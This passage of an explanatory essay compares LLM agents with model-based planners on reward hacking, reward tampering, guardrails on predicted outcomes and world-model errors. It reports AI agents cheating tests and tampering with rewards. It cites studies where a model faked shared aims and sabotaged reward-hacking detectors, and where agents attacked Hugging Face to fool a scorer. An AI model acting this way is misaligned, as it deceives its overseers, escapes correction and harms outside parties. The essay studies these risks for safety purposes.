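The factors are the probabilities that (1) safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones of similar ability, (2) some systems encounter inputs that lead them to seek power, (3) their power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity, and (4) this disempowerment is a catastrophe. Dividing the first and third factors by ten and halving the second lowers the overall probability to 0.05 percent. Halving the first and third and reducing the second by a quarter gives 1.9 percent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer both figures as illustrations, and no experiment supports the size of the reductions.

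LLMs can misgeneralize too. An LLM can understand a request perfectly and still have learned the wrong rule about when to help. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but it also explained how to steal without getting caught.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether a future LLM might have its own goals and insert them into an agent's plans. One reply they gave was that the LLM wouldn't know its text was controlling an agent. This is no longer true, because developers now train LLMs to act as agents and describe the available tools in the context. Their other reply is still somewhat persuasive. If the weights stay fixed during use, the LLM can pursue a long-term scheme only by recording it in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

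### How further training can undo the benefit

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected LLM agents to struggle with tasks that require practice, which would give developers a reason to return to reinforcement learning. They suggested adding separate modules that learn narrow skills from reward. Developers instead used RLVR to train the LLM itself on reward. This weakens the argument for LLM agents, because the reward can change how the LLM responds to the goal it receives in words.

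Suppose developers train a coding agent to repair programs and instruct it not to change the tests. The reward depends only on whether the tests pass:

expected reward = p · c + (1 − p) · h

Here p is the probability that the agent changes the tests, c is the chance that doing so earns the reward, and h is the chance that an honest repair does. Training can't set p directly, so let it adjust a number z, with p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope it follows is

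d(expected reward) / dz = p(1 − p)(c − h)

The instruction does not appear in this formula. The LLM understands it and usually obeys, so p may start very small, but training will still raise p whenever cheating works more often than honest repair. If c is 0.95 and h is 0.4, the slope is 0.005 when the agent cheats 1 percent of the time and 0.14 when it cheats half the time, so the habit spreads slowly at first and much faster once it is common.

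If the developers improve the check so that changing the tests always fails, c becomes 0 and training reduces cheating. Training on impossible tasks increases cheating, because h is 0 and only cheating can earn a reward.

Developers of an LLM agent need good reward functions for everything they train it on, even though its users don't have to write one. The benefit that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe therefore depends on how carefully developers design this training. It is greatest for an LLM with little reward-based training, which is no longer true of the leading agents.

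### Plans that reward corrects too late

Planning creates a further problem because the real reward arrives only after an agent has acted. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes explains that an agent therefore generally uses its learned value function to compare complex, long-term plans. In MuZero, a neural network produces both the predicted rewards and the final value estimate, and either can be wrong.

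Ordinary mistakes correct themselves. Imagine a delivery robot that values a shortcut through a flower bed at 10 and the road at 5. It takes the shortcut, and the total reward turns out to be −20. If each experience moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the result, the new value is

10 + 0.2 × (−20 − 10) = 4

The robot will take the road next time, and its mistake ruined only one flower bed. But if an agent copies itself to a computer outside its developers' control, or rewrites its own reward function, correcting the estimate afterwards doesn't undo what it did. The value function is also least reliable for plans unlike anything in training, and a planner is useful because it can find such plans.

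Byrnes compares this with how people treat addictive drugs. Many people refuse to try a drug they would find highly rewarding, since they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an addiction even take medicine to block the drug's effects, which amounts to editing their own reward function to match their values. This is sensible for a person, but it means that an AI agent might prevent the reward from changing the goals it has already learned, even though its designer intended the reward to shape those goals.

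A deployed LLM agent can also misjudge an unfamiliar situation, and its weights won't change until the developers train it again. An agent with continual learning could correct everyday mistakes sooner, but this doesn't help if a single mistake can put the agent beyond correction.

### When an agent gains by changing its reward

Reward tampering is the special case in which the agent alters the reward function or its input signal. In a 1954 experiment, rats could press a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure center, and some forgot to eat and sleep. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes when an AI agent has an incentive to do something similar. The paper defines an agent as having an incentive to cause an event if the agent can cause it and the event would increase its reward.

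In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each step, it receives

reward = d · (diamonds in the goal area) + r · (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds but have mistakenly set d to −1 and r to 1. The user stands on one of the squares and corrects both settings if the agent passes. The agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on two other squares. The table shows the reward per step for three outcomes.

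| In the goal area | Original settings (d = −1, r = 1) | User's correction (d = 1, r = −1) | Agent's alteration (d = 1, r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Whether the agent tampers depends on which reward function it uses to score the future. A standard RL agent planning at time k maximizes

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state at a future time t and Θₜ is the reward function that will be in force then. The highest reward in the table is 2, so the agent changes the settings and collects both rocks and diamonds. The alternative is to maximize

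Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

which scores every future state with the present reward function, Θₖ. This agent considers only the column for the original settings, so it gains nothing directly from changing them.

The agent may still have a reason to prevent changes to its reward function. If it takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behavior, it will avoid the user, because the correction would lead it to collect diamonds, which its present reward function scores at −1. It therefore keeps the faulty settings and collects rocks. If it instead plans as though its present reward function will guide all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or to seek out the squares that change the settings. It passes the user, who corrects the reward function, and then collects diamonds as intended.

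Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent of this last kind has no incentive to influence its reward function, under two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score the state of the world the same way regardless of which reward function is in force. The first assumption could easily fail. For example, if other people or AIs could inspect the reward function, the agent might alter it to appear more cooperative. For the agent that foresees changes in its own behavior, the result also requires that changes to the reward function reveal nothing about the world. That agent's only possible incentive regarding the reward function is then to preserve it, which protects against accidental changes but also works against deliberate corrections.

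An agent can also falsify the input to its reward function without changing the function itself. A self-driving car might exploit a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have reached its destination, or the agent in the grid might tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Scoring the future with the present reward function doesn't prevent this, because a function that counts diamonds in the camera image will also count the pictures.

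One solution is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. An agent that has taped a picture to its camera can still keep track of where the real diamonds are if its world model is good enough. But this works only if the model's latent state contains the relevant facts and the reward function interprets that state correctly. MuZero's model is poorly suited to this because it can discard much of the information in the agent's observations.

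The incentive to tamper depends on the agent's design. An LLM agent in ordinary use receives no reward, so the analysis applies only to its training. If its environment allowed tampering, MuZero could learn to predict the altered reward and plan to obtain it, as a standard RL agent would. A JEPA planner scores outcomes by their distance from a picture of the goal, so it has no learned reward to increase. It could still be fooled by false input, such as a photograph of a stacked block placed in front of its camera.

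These proofs concern incentives and don't address which reward to choose. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can do great harm without tampering if it maximizes a badly designed reward. The proofs also assume that the agent maximizes the objective its designers gave it, but goal misgeneralization can lead it to pursue a different one.

### Would an advanced agent pursue reward?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent would probably tamper with its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from its experience so far whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera reads. It can find out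 by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

An agent that plans rationally has a good reason to try this. Suppose it has been receiving a reward of 0.7 per step, expects to run for another 1,000 steps, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that only the camera matters. If that is true, the paper would increase its total reward by 0.3 × 1,000, or 300. The expected gain is 30, while a one-step test would lose at most 0.7. Once the agent learned that the paper worked, it would have an incentive to keep control of the camera and to use more and more resources to stop anyone from interfering.

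The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and understand the value of testing them. Its learning must not strongly favor the explanation its designers intended, and it must lose little by running the test. The agent must also have enough possible actions to take control of its reward, and be able to beat the people who try to stop it. These conditions are demanding, but a company that wanted a superhuman scientist would aim for several of them.

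Using the agent's current reward function to score predicted futures would not easily solve this problem. The agent would need a reward function it could apply to predicted states, but in the camera example it learns about its reward only by receiving it. The same would be true of an agent whose reward came from exam results or customer ratings.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, questions whether trained agents pursue reward. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argues that reward mainly determines which computations training strengthens. If a robot receives reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens whatever led it to do so, which might be as simple as a tendency to pick up trash when it sees some. The robot need not have a concept of reward. If it later discovered a button that gave it unlimited reward, it might avoid the button, because pressing it would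 train the robot to care about buttons instead of trash.

Turner's argument applies to model-free methods that adjust a policy directly, including the standard algorithms for RLHF and RLVR. It is a good reason to doubt that training LLM agents on reward is enough to make them seek reward for its own sake. It applies less well to a planner that adds up predicted rewards, because such a planner chooses its actions partly by the reward it expects from them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument is about agents of this kind that plan far ahead and learn what causes their reward.

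A planner that relies mostly on its value function falls in between. It learns its values from past rewards, but it may come to value trash, keys or anything else that predicted reward in training. Turner's argument is therefore only partly reassuring. An agent that doesn't pursue reward has less reason to seize control of its reward, but its designers will find it harder to know what its goals are.

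### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton propose to give experience-trained agents rewards from measured events, such as exam results, profits or carbon dioxide levels. They recognize that an agent maximizing a single measurement would be hard to steer towards whatever its user wanted. The reward function could therefore be a neural network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", a simple version might be

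reward = w₁ · (heart-rate score) + w₂ · (hours of sleep) + w₃ · (steps taken)

The reward function's weights w would then be adjusted to increase the user's satisfaction, while the agent maximizes the reward. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system. They think developers could often correct a bad reward step by step, so that an agent making paperclips would change course before it consumed the Earth's resources. They add that this can't guarantee perfect alignment.

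Byrnes thinks the plan would fail. An agent could increase the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or increase the hours of sleep by drugging the user. If the goal was for the user to learn Spanish, it could bribe the examiner. It could also raise measured satisfaction by pressuring the user into giving positive feedback.

Adjusting the weights might not help. Suppose the reward is hours of sleep plus thousands of steps. Good coaching leads to 7.5 hours and 8,000 steps, for a reward of 15.5. By putting the tracker on a paint shaker, the agent could record 40,000 steps and receive 47.5. If the user complains and the weight on steps drops to zero, the best strategy becomes whatever records the most sleep. Byrnes compares the choice of weights to a snake pit with 100 dimensions, in which every option leads to dangerous behavior.

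Byrnes argues this through examples and doesn't prove that every combination is dangerous. His worst cases involve an agent that is both extremely capable and willing to do anything for a higher score. A less capable agent that attached a tracker to a paint shaker would probably get caught, and its developers could fix the reward. Byrnes accepts that this trial and error works today and will keep working for a while. He expects it to fail once agents plan well enough to treat correction as another obstacle to their goals, and he thinks the change would be fairly sudden.

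So the two sides agree that early versions will have faults that developers can correct. They disagree about whether these corrections will fix the reward before the agent can prevent further ones. Silver and Sutton's comparison with human goal-setting is weakest here, because an employer can usually dismiss an employee who exploits a badly set goal. Silver said on DeepMind's podcast that he did not claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research.

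The analysis of reward tampering shows what their proposal leaves out. Silver and Sutton do not say how the agent should treat future changes to its reward function. A standard RL agent would have an incentive to steer the user's feedback towards rewards that are easy to earn, and an agent that foresaw changes in its own behavior might try to prevent them. Everitt and colleagues describe a third approach, in which the agent treats the user's true goal as unknown and learns about it from feedback:

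P(goal | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | goal) · P(goal)

Under assumptions similar to the earlier ones, this agent's only incentive regarding feedback is to make it more informative. It would gain nothing by bribing the user to praise it, as long as it understood that paid praise reveals little about what the user wants. But it might question the user more forcefully than the user would like. The designers must also specify P(feedback | goal), which describes how people with a given goal would respond. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

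Another option is to reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This would give the agent less reason to gain power over the user. Google DeepMind researchers have studied a related method called MONA. Byrnes thinks the approach is too limiting. It gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton regard as a main advantage of their agents.

Byrnes makes a more general objection in another essay from 2025, about what he calls "behaviorist" reward functions. These depend only on what the agent observably does and on the results. He argues that punishing an agent for lying or stealing under such a reward teaches it "don't get caught", because a theft that nobody notices is never punished. A simple example shows why larger penalties don't solve this. Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns 1 extra point if nobody notices it and costs 10 points if somebody does. If q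 is the probability of getting caught, the expected gain is

(1 − q) · 1 − q · 10 = 1 − 11q

The agent gains by cheating whenever q is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers the threshold to about 1 percent. Unless detection is perfect, an agent that can estimate its chances of getting caught does better by cheating selectively than by staying honest.

This shows which rule earns the most reward, but training may not produce it. If the agent never tries the shortcut when nobody would notice, it may learn never to take it. An LLM that has already picked up a tendency towards honesty from human text is more likely to learn this than an agent that explores from scratch. Byrnes suspects that human social instincts avoid the problem in another way, because the brain's reward depends on what a person is thinking as well as on what they do.

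### What reward training has done to LLM agents

Byrnes predicted, based partly on theory and partly on users' reports, that more reward training makes LLMs more ruthless. Better evidence came in November 2025, when Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

Researchers gave a pretrained LLM information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic training tasks where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways the reward had never encouraged. It cooperated with malicious users in test scenarios and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the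 time. Standard RLHF then made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but much of the misbehavior remained when it acted as an agent.

The study shows that learning to cheat for reward on some tasks can change an LLM's behavior far beyond those tasks. This is more worrying than simple reward hacking, because fixing the original tasks afterwards would not necessarily remove the wider change. The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and told the model how to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in products.

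In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents' main goal seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

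Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are like this. Many agents could already produce the answers but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI was not doing. Agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group find a way to fool the scorer.

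This resembles the coding example with h set to 0, where only cheating can succeed. But an evaluation doesn't normally change an agent's weights, so a good score wouldn't have reinforced the agents' behavior. A natural explanation is that earlier training had taught them to satisfy scorers and the habit carried over. In that case, the incident would be goal misgeneralization as well as an attempt at reward hacking.

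Other details suggest the agents weren't simply maximizing their own scores. Some risked failing their own tasks, or gave up their remaining chances, to get information for other agents. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens a variety of habits without making an agent pursue reward itself. According to one researcher cited by METR, some of the agents' training had taught them to collaborate, which might explain their behavior.

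METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. The investigators also could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, and they relied heavily on AI tools that sometimes made mistakes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations into whether misbehavior can be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs. The incident is consistent with the prediction that more reward training brings ruthless behavior, but it does not establish that reward training was the cause.

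It also counts against one of Byrnes's more optimistic predictions. When a reader of his 2025 essay mentioned the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, he replied that this was probably a minor flaw that companies would correct very soon. He reasoned that if a model can learn from feedback to get the right answer in mathematics, it can learn not to lie and cheat the same way. Over a year later, agents from the same company were still making elaborate efforts to cheat. Either the fix is harder than he expected, or developers have not applied it thoroughly enough.

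*AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2026) argues that deployed AI agents fail in ways that reinforcement learning researchers have studied for decades. Like any RL agent, these agents receive observations and feedback, take actions and pursue long-term objectives. This similarity is a good reason to borrow methods from reinforcement learning. But it does not show that the agents acquired their goals in the same way, because the same description fits both an agent that imitates people and one that learned from reward.

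The contrast is fading in one respect, because LLM agents now show reward hacking, and reward training is a plausible cause of their wider misbehavior. Neither the Anthropic study nor METR's account suggests that the agents had a planner like MuZero's, so these behaviors don't seem to require one. The evidence therefore supports Byrnes's concern about reward more than any claim about the effects of adding a world model.

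But LLMs still differ from agents trained on reward alone in how they generalize. MacDiarmid and co-authors found that when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, but kept the rewards the same, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. Their explanation is that the model had learned from human text to associate cheating with other bad behavior, and the instruction broke the association. Developers could not use this method on an agent like MuZero, which doesn't understand language and has not learned associations from human text.

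## Setting goals and limits on predicted outcomes

A planner predicts where each candidate plan would lead before it picks one, so its developers can program it to reject every plan whose predicted result is unacceptable. An LLM agent on its own has no step where developers could add this check. Several researchers therefore expect model-based agents to be easier to control. The check works only if the predictions are accurate and someone defines "unacceptable" precisely enough for a computer to apply.

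### LeCun's objectives and guardrails

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) described an agent that chooses its actions to minimize a number called its cost. One component, the intrinsic cost, is written by hand by the designers and measures how bad a current or predicted situation is. LeCun specified that neither learning nor outside interference should be able to change it, so that the agent's behavior can't drift. Another component, the critic, learns to estimate future intrinsic cost, which makes it a value function for costs instead of rewards.

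LeCun wanted some of the cost terms to act as safety guardrails. In *World Models*, a lecture he gave in April 2026, the guardrails have their own place in the planning problem. In symbols, the planner must

choose actions a₀, a₁, … to minimize C(final state)

subject to Gᵢ(sₜ) ≤ Lᵢ for every guardrail i and every step t

where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The world model f predicts each latent state from the one before it. C is the task cost, such as the distance from the goal state in a JEPA planner. Each Gᵢ turns a predicted state into a safety cost, and Lᵢ is the highest such cost the designers will accept.

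Suppose a robot has to carry a knife across a kitchen. The direct route takes 10 seconds and passes 0.2 meters from a person, while a detour takes 14 seconds and stays 1.2 meters away. If a guardrail requires a distance of at least 1 meter, the planner discards the direct route, no matter how much time it would save. The designers might instead add a penalty to the task cost:

total cost = seconds + λ · (meters too close)

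With λ = 4, the direct route has a cost of 10 + 4 × 0.8 = 13.2, which is less than the detour's 14, so the robot carries the knife past the person. With λ = 10, the direct route's cost rises to 18, and the robot takes the detour. A large enough gain on the task can always outweigh a penalty, but not a strict limit. LeCun wrote of "cost terms" in 2022, which suggests penalties, whereas his 2026 lecture describes a search "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests strict limits.

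LeCun also wants the agent to plan at several levels of detail. His example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. The top level's goal is to reduce the distance to Paris, and it gives the level below the subgoal of reaching the airport. That level breaks the subgoal into going down to the street and finding a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails, so a higher level could rule out an unsafe itinerary and a lower one could keep the agent from stepping into traffic.

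In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) described the aim as systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that developers make LLMs safe by fine-tuning them.

### What sampling leaves out

Sampling an LLM agent's next command produces no predicted state sₜ, so a guardrail function has nothing to measure. Developers can only train the LLM to make harmful commands unlikely. If training lowers the probability of a harmful command to 1 in 10,000 per decision, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions has a 63 percent chance of issuing at least one.

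The program around the LLM can block commands, but it usually checks the commands themselves, not their consequences. For example, a rule against deleting files would not stop a script that overwrites them with blank pages. A guardrail on predicted outcomes would block both actions if the world model predicted that the files' contents would disappear.

An LLM can describe the likely effects of an action in its chain of thought, and an LLM agent that checks its commands with a text world model has a step like the one LeCun proposes. LeCun's lecture therefore goes too far in claiming that LLM agents have no way to imagine the effects of their actions. His argument is strongest against agents that act without either kind of check. According to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun said he does not understand how people can even think of building agents that can't predict the consequences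 of their actions.

Some model-based agents have no predicted plans for a guardrail to reject. Dreamer 3, for example, acts without lookahead. MuZero does search, but its latent state may leave out what the guardrail has to measure. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that a model that predicts reward can represent two situations identically even when they differ in something that determines which action is safe.

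### Proving that a system stays within its limits

David Dalrymple and co-authors, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, made a stronger proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want a mathematical guarantee in addition to a check on each plan. Their framework has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what remains uncertain.
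- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

A typical guarantee would have the form

P(system violates the specification | world model) ≤ ε

where ε is a very small probability. In a warehouse, LeCun's planner would predict the result of one route and check that the robot hits nobody. The verifier would have to cover every position and movement of the workers that the world model allows, and show that the total risk of a collision over a year stays below, say, one in a million.

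This approach is attractive partly because people need not understand or trust the AI that produces the plan. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so a small, simple program could check the work of a very capable system. However, the world model must be in a form that verification tools can analyze, and the latent states of MuZero or a JEPA planner would be poorly suited to this.

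The guarantee also covers only what the world model describes. If the model includes only adult workers, the proof does not cover a child who has crawled under a shelf. Operators could continually compare predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup controller when the two differ, but this helps only if they notice the difference in time. Engineers already verify software and control systems, but only where they have good mathematical models.

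### Replacing the goal of a trained planner

Separating an agent's goal from its world model could also let developers change the goal without retraining the model. A JEPA planner already allows this, but MuZero's goal is harder to replace because it is part of the learned value function.

John Wentworth's *Just Retarget the Search* (2022) proposes a way to set goals for less transparent agents. It assumes that training produces a general search process inside the network that can work towards many goals, and that the network learns a concept close to what the designers want, such as human values or the user's intentions. Researchers would use interpretability tools to find both, then make the concept the search's goal. They would not need to write a reward function for human values, because the agent would have learned the concept as part of learning about people.

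Byrnes described a similar idea for agents with a learned value function in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). The agent would first learn a world model, for example by watching many videos. Developers would then find the pattern in its latent state that represents "human flourishing" and edit the value function to give that pattern a high value. The planner would then prefer plans it associates with human flourishing.

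Association is imprecise, though, so the edited agent might also place a high value on films about flourishing people. The concept's meaning could change too as the agent learns. Byrnes wrote that he had no strong reason to believe the plan would either work or fail.

Small experiments show that researchers can redirect an agent by editing its network. Changing the Sokoban agent's internal plans usually changed its route. In 2023 Alex Turner and co-authors studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in a maze and identified 11 channels in its network that tracked the cheese's position. They could often send the agent to a square of their choice by changing a single number in one channel, though this worked less well for squares far from its usual path. Both networks represent their surroundings as a grid, so it was fairly easy to see where to make the change, but a goal such as human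 flourishing has no position on a grid.

A user can change an LLM agent's goal by typing a sentence, but the LLM may interpret the instruction correctly and still produce behavior that was rewarded in training instead. Editing a planner's goal would be more direct, because the new goal would control the search itself.

### How well safe planning works

Researchers have tested limits on predicted costs mostly with simulated robots. In Safety-Gymnasium, a common benchmark, robots drive or walk to goals, press buttons and push objects. They earn reward for progress and incur a safety cost when they touch hazards. In 2023, a team led by Weidong Huang published SafeDreamer, which added a safety cost to the third generation of Dreamer and planned within a limit on it. The team reported almost no safety violations on this benchmark, including when the robot saw only camera images.

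Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, tested a newer method called SPOWL. Its world model predicts safety costs as well as rewards, and it plans three steps ahead, with value functions to estimate what comes later. The planner considers only action sequences that satisfy

predicted safety cost ≤ d

When the fixed limit d was too low, the robot hardly explored and learned little, but when it was higher, violations rose steeply. Violations can also add up because the limit covers only a short planning horizon. A limit of 1 over three steps still permits about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. SPOWL therefore sets d to the average predicted cost of action sequences from a separately trained cautious policy. It executes the planned action only if, according to the value functions, that action is at least as rewarding and as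 safe as the cautious policy's own choice.

The table compares SPOWL with SafeDreamer and with TD-MPC2, a planner that ignores safety costs. All three trained for 5 million steps and received positions and distance readings instead of images. Each cell gives the reward and then the safety cost per episode.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | SPOWL | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 27.5 / 52.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
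| Point robot, goals with more hazards | 27.4 / 179.0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 33.4 / 103.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| Car, reach goals | 34.8 / 51.2 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 |
| Dog-like robot, reach goals | 27.9 / 72.6 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 |

SPOWL cut the safety cost by at least 94 percent on every task tested. The reward barely fell on the easiest task but dropped by 70 percent on the button task. SafeDreamer was often safer, but only because it achieved very little.

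These results support LeCun's view that limits on predicted outcomes can change behavior a great deal. The limits do not guarantee safety, since every SPOWL agent still incurred some cost. The robots also had to learn what was dangerous by touching it. On the easiest task, SPOWL's average cost during training was 0.0133 per step, or about 66,500 over 5 million steps, which is acceptable in a simulator but would not be in a real kitchen.

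### How a planner finds its model's mistakes

A limit applies to the predicted outcome, so a plan can satisfy it and still cause harm if the prediction is wrong. Searching through many plans makes this more likely, even when the world model is right on average.

Suppose a planner considers 100 plans, each with a true safety cost of 12, and the limit is 10. The world model's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Any one plan has about a 2.3 percent chance of receiving a predicted cost below 10. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 unsafe plans passes is

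1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Dangerous shortcuts often save time, so an unsafe plan that is mistakenly predicted to stay within the limits may well have the lowest task cost too, in which case the planner chooses it. A world model that makes this mistake for one unsafe plan in 43 can therefore lead to an unsafe choice nine times out of ten. The same effect distorts predictions of task cost, because the plan with the best predicted result is more likely than an average plan to be overrated.

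David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in a 2018 paper, also called *World Models*. Their agent played a game based on Doom in which monsters throw fireballs, and its score was the number of steps it survived. They trained a world model of the game on recordings of random play, then trained a small controller entirely inside that model.

In some versions the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could move so that it vanished. The real game had no such loophole. Ha and Schmidhuber found that they could make the loopholes less reliable by raising the temperature, which made the world model's predictions more random:

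| Temperature | Steps survived in the world model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived in the world model for nearly the maximum of 2,100 steps per game. In the real game, it did worse than an agent that moved at random, which survived for 210 steps. At a temperature of 1.15, it survived in the real game well past the 750 steps that counted as solving it.

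This controller used the world model for training rather than planning, but both processes select whatever the model scores highly. An agent that keeps practising in the real environment, as MuZero does, can correct such errors, but the correction comes too late if the first failure is a disaster.

### Text world models under attack

An attacker can also deliberately look for a model's mistakes. Imgrund and colleagues tested how often this would succeed against Qwen-AgentWorld and Code World Model, the two text world models for computer work. They had a free LLM write 700 short terminal scripts, 100 for each of seven likely causes of error. For each script, both world models predicted what the terminal would show after 30 seconds and the exit code, a number that indicates whether the script succeeded. They then ran the scripts in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and counted a prediction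 as correct only if it matched the result exactly.

| What made the script hard to predict | Qwen-AgentWorld: output correct | Code World Model: output correct |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in comments | 96% | 55% |
| Misleading names or structure | 91% | 31% |
| Long computations | 48% | 31% |
| Differences between software versions | 41% | 9% |
| Chance or timing | 31% | 9% |
| Very long output | 25% | 16% |
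| Dependence on a network, clock or device | 5% | 11% |
| All scripts | 48% | 23% |

The 95 percent failure rate comes from Qwen-AgentWorld's results on scripts that depend on outside conditions such as the network or the time. Many of these results were impossible to predict from the script alone, and a clock reading that was one second off counted as a failure. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often an error would have let something harmful happen. Both models were better at predicting the exit code, which Qwen-AgentWorld got right 91 percent of the time and Code World Model 77 percent.

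More worryingly, the models tend to miss failures. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the right exit code 97 percent of the time when a script finished normally, but only 49 percent of the time when a script ran out of time or memory. Code World Model was right in only 1 percent of those failures. In a separate test with a one-hour time limit, both models underestimated the running time in 95 percent of cases. A safety check that relies on such predictions will approve too many scripts.

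In an example from Imgrund and colleagues, a cleanup script empties a folder whose location it takes from a setting. The world model predicts that the script will remove some leftover files, but this prediction depends on the setting existing, as it would on GitHub's automated build servers. On the real computer the setting is missing, so the script empties a folder of essential system programs.

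Better training can't remove all of these failures. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will finish, so no world model can predict all running times. Others look fixable. Qwen-AgentWorld almost always ignored malicious instructions in comments, a type of attack that works well against ordinary LLMs. The researchers think this may be because it learned to simulate programs rather than follow instructions. They knew of no publicly available agent that relied on a text world model, and they did not publish a complete attack on one.

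### Defending a planner against bad predictions

The obvious remedy is to leave a margin for error. The planner can estimate its uncertainty u about each prediction and accept a plan only if

predicted safety cost + k · u ≤ limit

In the earlier example, u is 1, so with k = 2 an unsafe plan passes only if the model underestimates its cost by at least 4, which happens about once in 32,000 plans. Among 100 unsafe plans, the chance that at least one passes falls from 90 percent to 0.3 percent. But a planner that searched 100,000 unsafe plans would still have a 96 percent chance of finding one that passes, so the margin has to grow with the number of plans searched.

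Planners often estimate u by training several world models and measuring how much their predictions differ. This works when the models make different mistakes. If they were all trained on recordings in which nobody carried a knife past a child, their predictions about that situation may match and all be wrong. The way the planner combines several estimates also matters. Latyshev and colleagues found that using the lowest of several cost estimates led to dangerous violations, while using the highest made the robot perform poorly, so they used the average.

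Wang and colleagues sort defenses by the stage at which an error enters the system. These are some of their examples:

| Where the error enters | Defense | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | ReSim | Adds examples of bad driving, so that the model learns what follows from dangerous actions |
| Latent state | RePo | Trains the latent state to leave out visual distractions |
| Predictions | MOPO | Lowers the predicted reward where the model is uncertain |
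| Choice of plan | SafeDreamer | Limits the predicted safety cost |
| Execution | Shielding | Replaces actions that would break a formal rule |
| Later learning | AdaWM | Retrains the model or the policy when conditions change |

A shield can be a separate program with its own simple model, so it may catch a mistake that the planner's world model makes. LeCun's guardrails lack this independence because they use the same predicted states as the task cost. If the world model fails to predict that a person will step into the robot's path, the task cost and the guardrail will both be wrong.

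Imgrund and colleagues recommend treating both the agent and its world model as untrusted. The surrounding program should look up the date or the state of the network instead of having the model predict them, and then use the same values in the real run. For scripts that involve chance, the program can get several predictions from the model and compare them. It should also cap the time and memory that a script can use on the real computer. The cap needs no prediction, so it works even when the model is wrong. Developers of LLM agents can use such a cap just as easily.

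### Who can write the guardrails?

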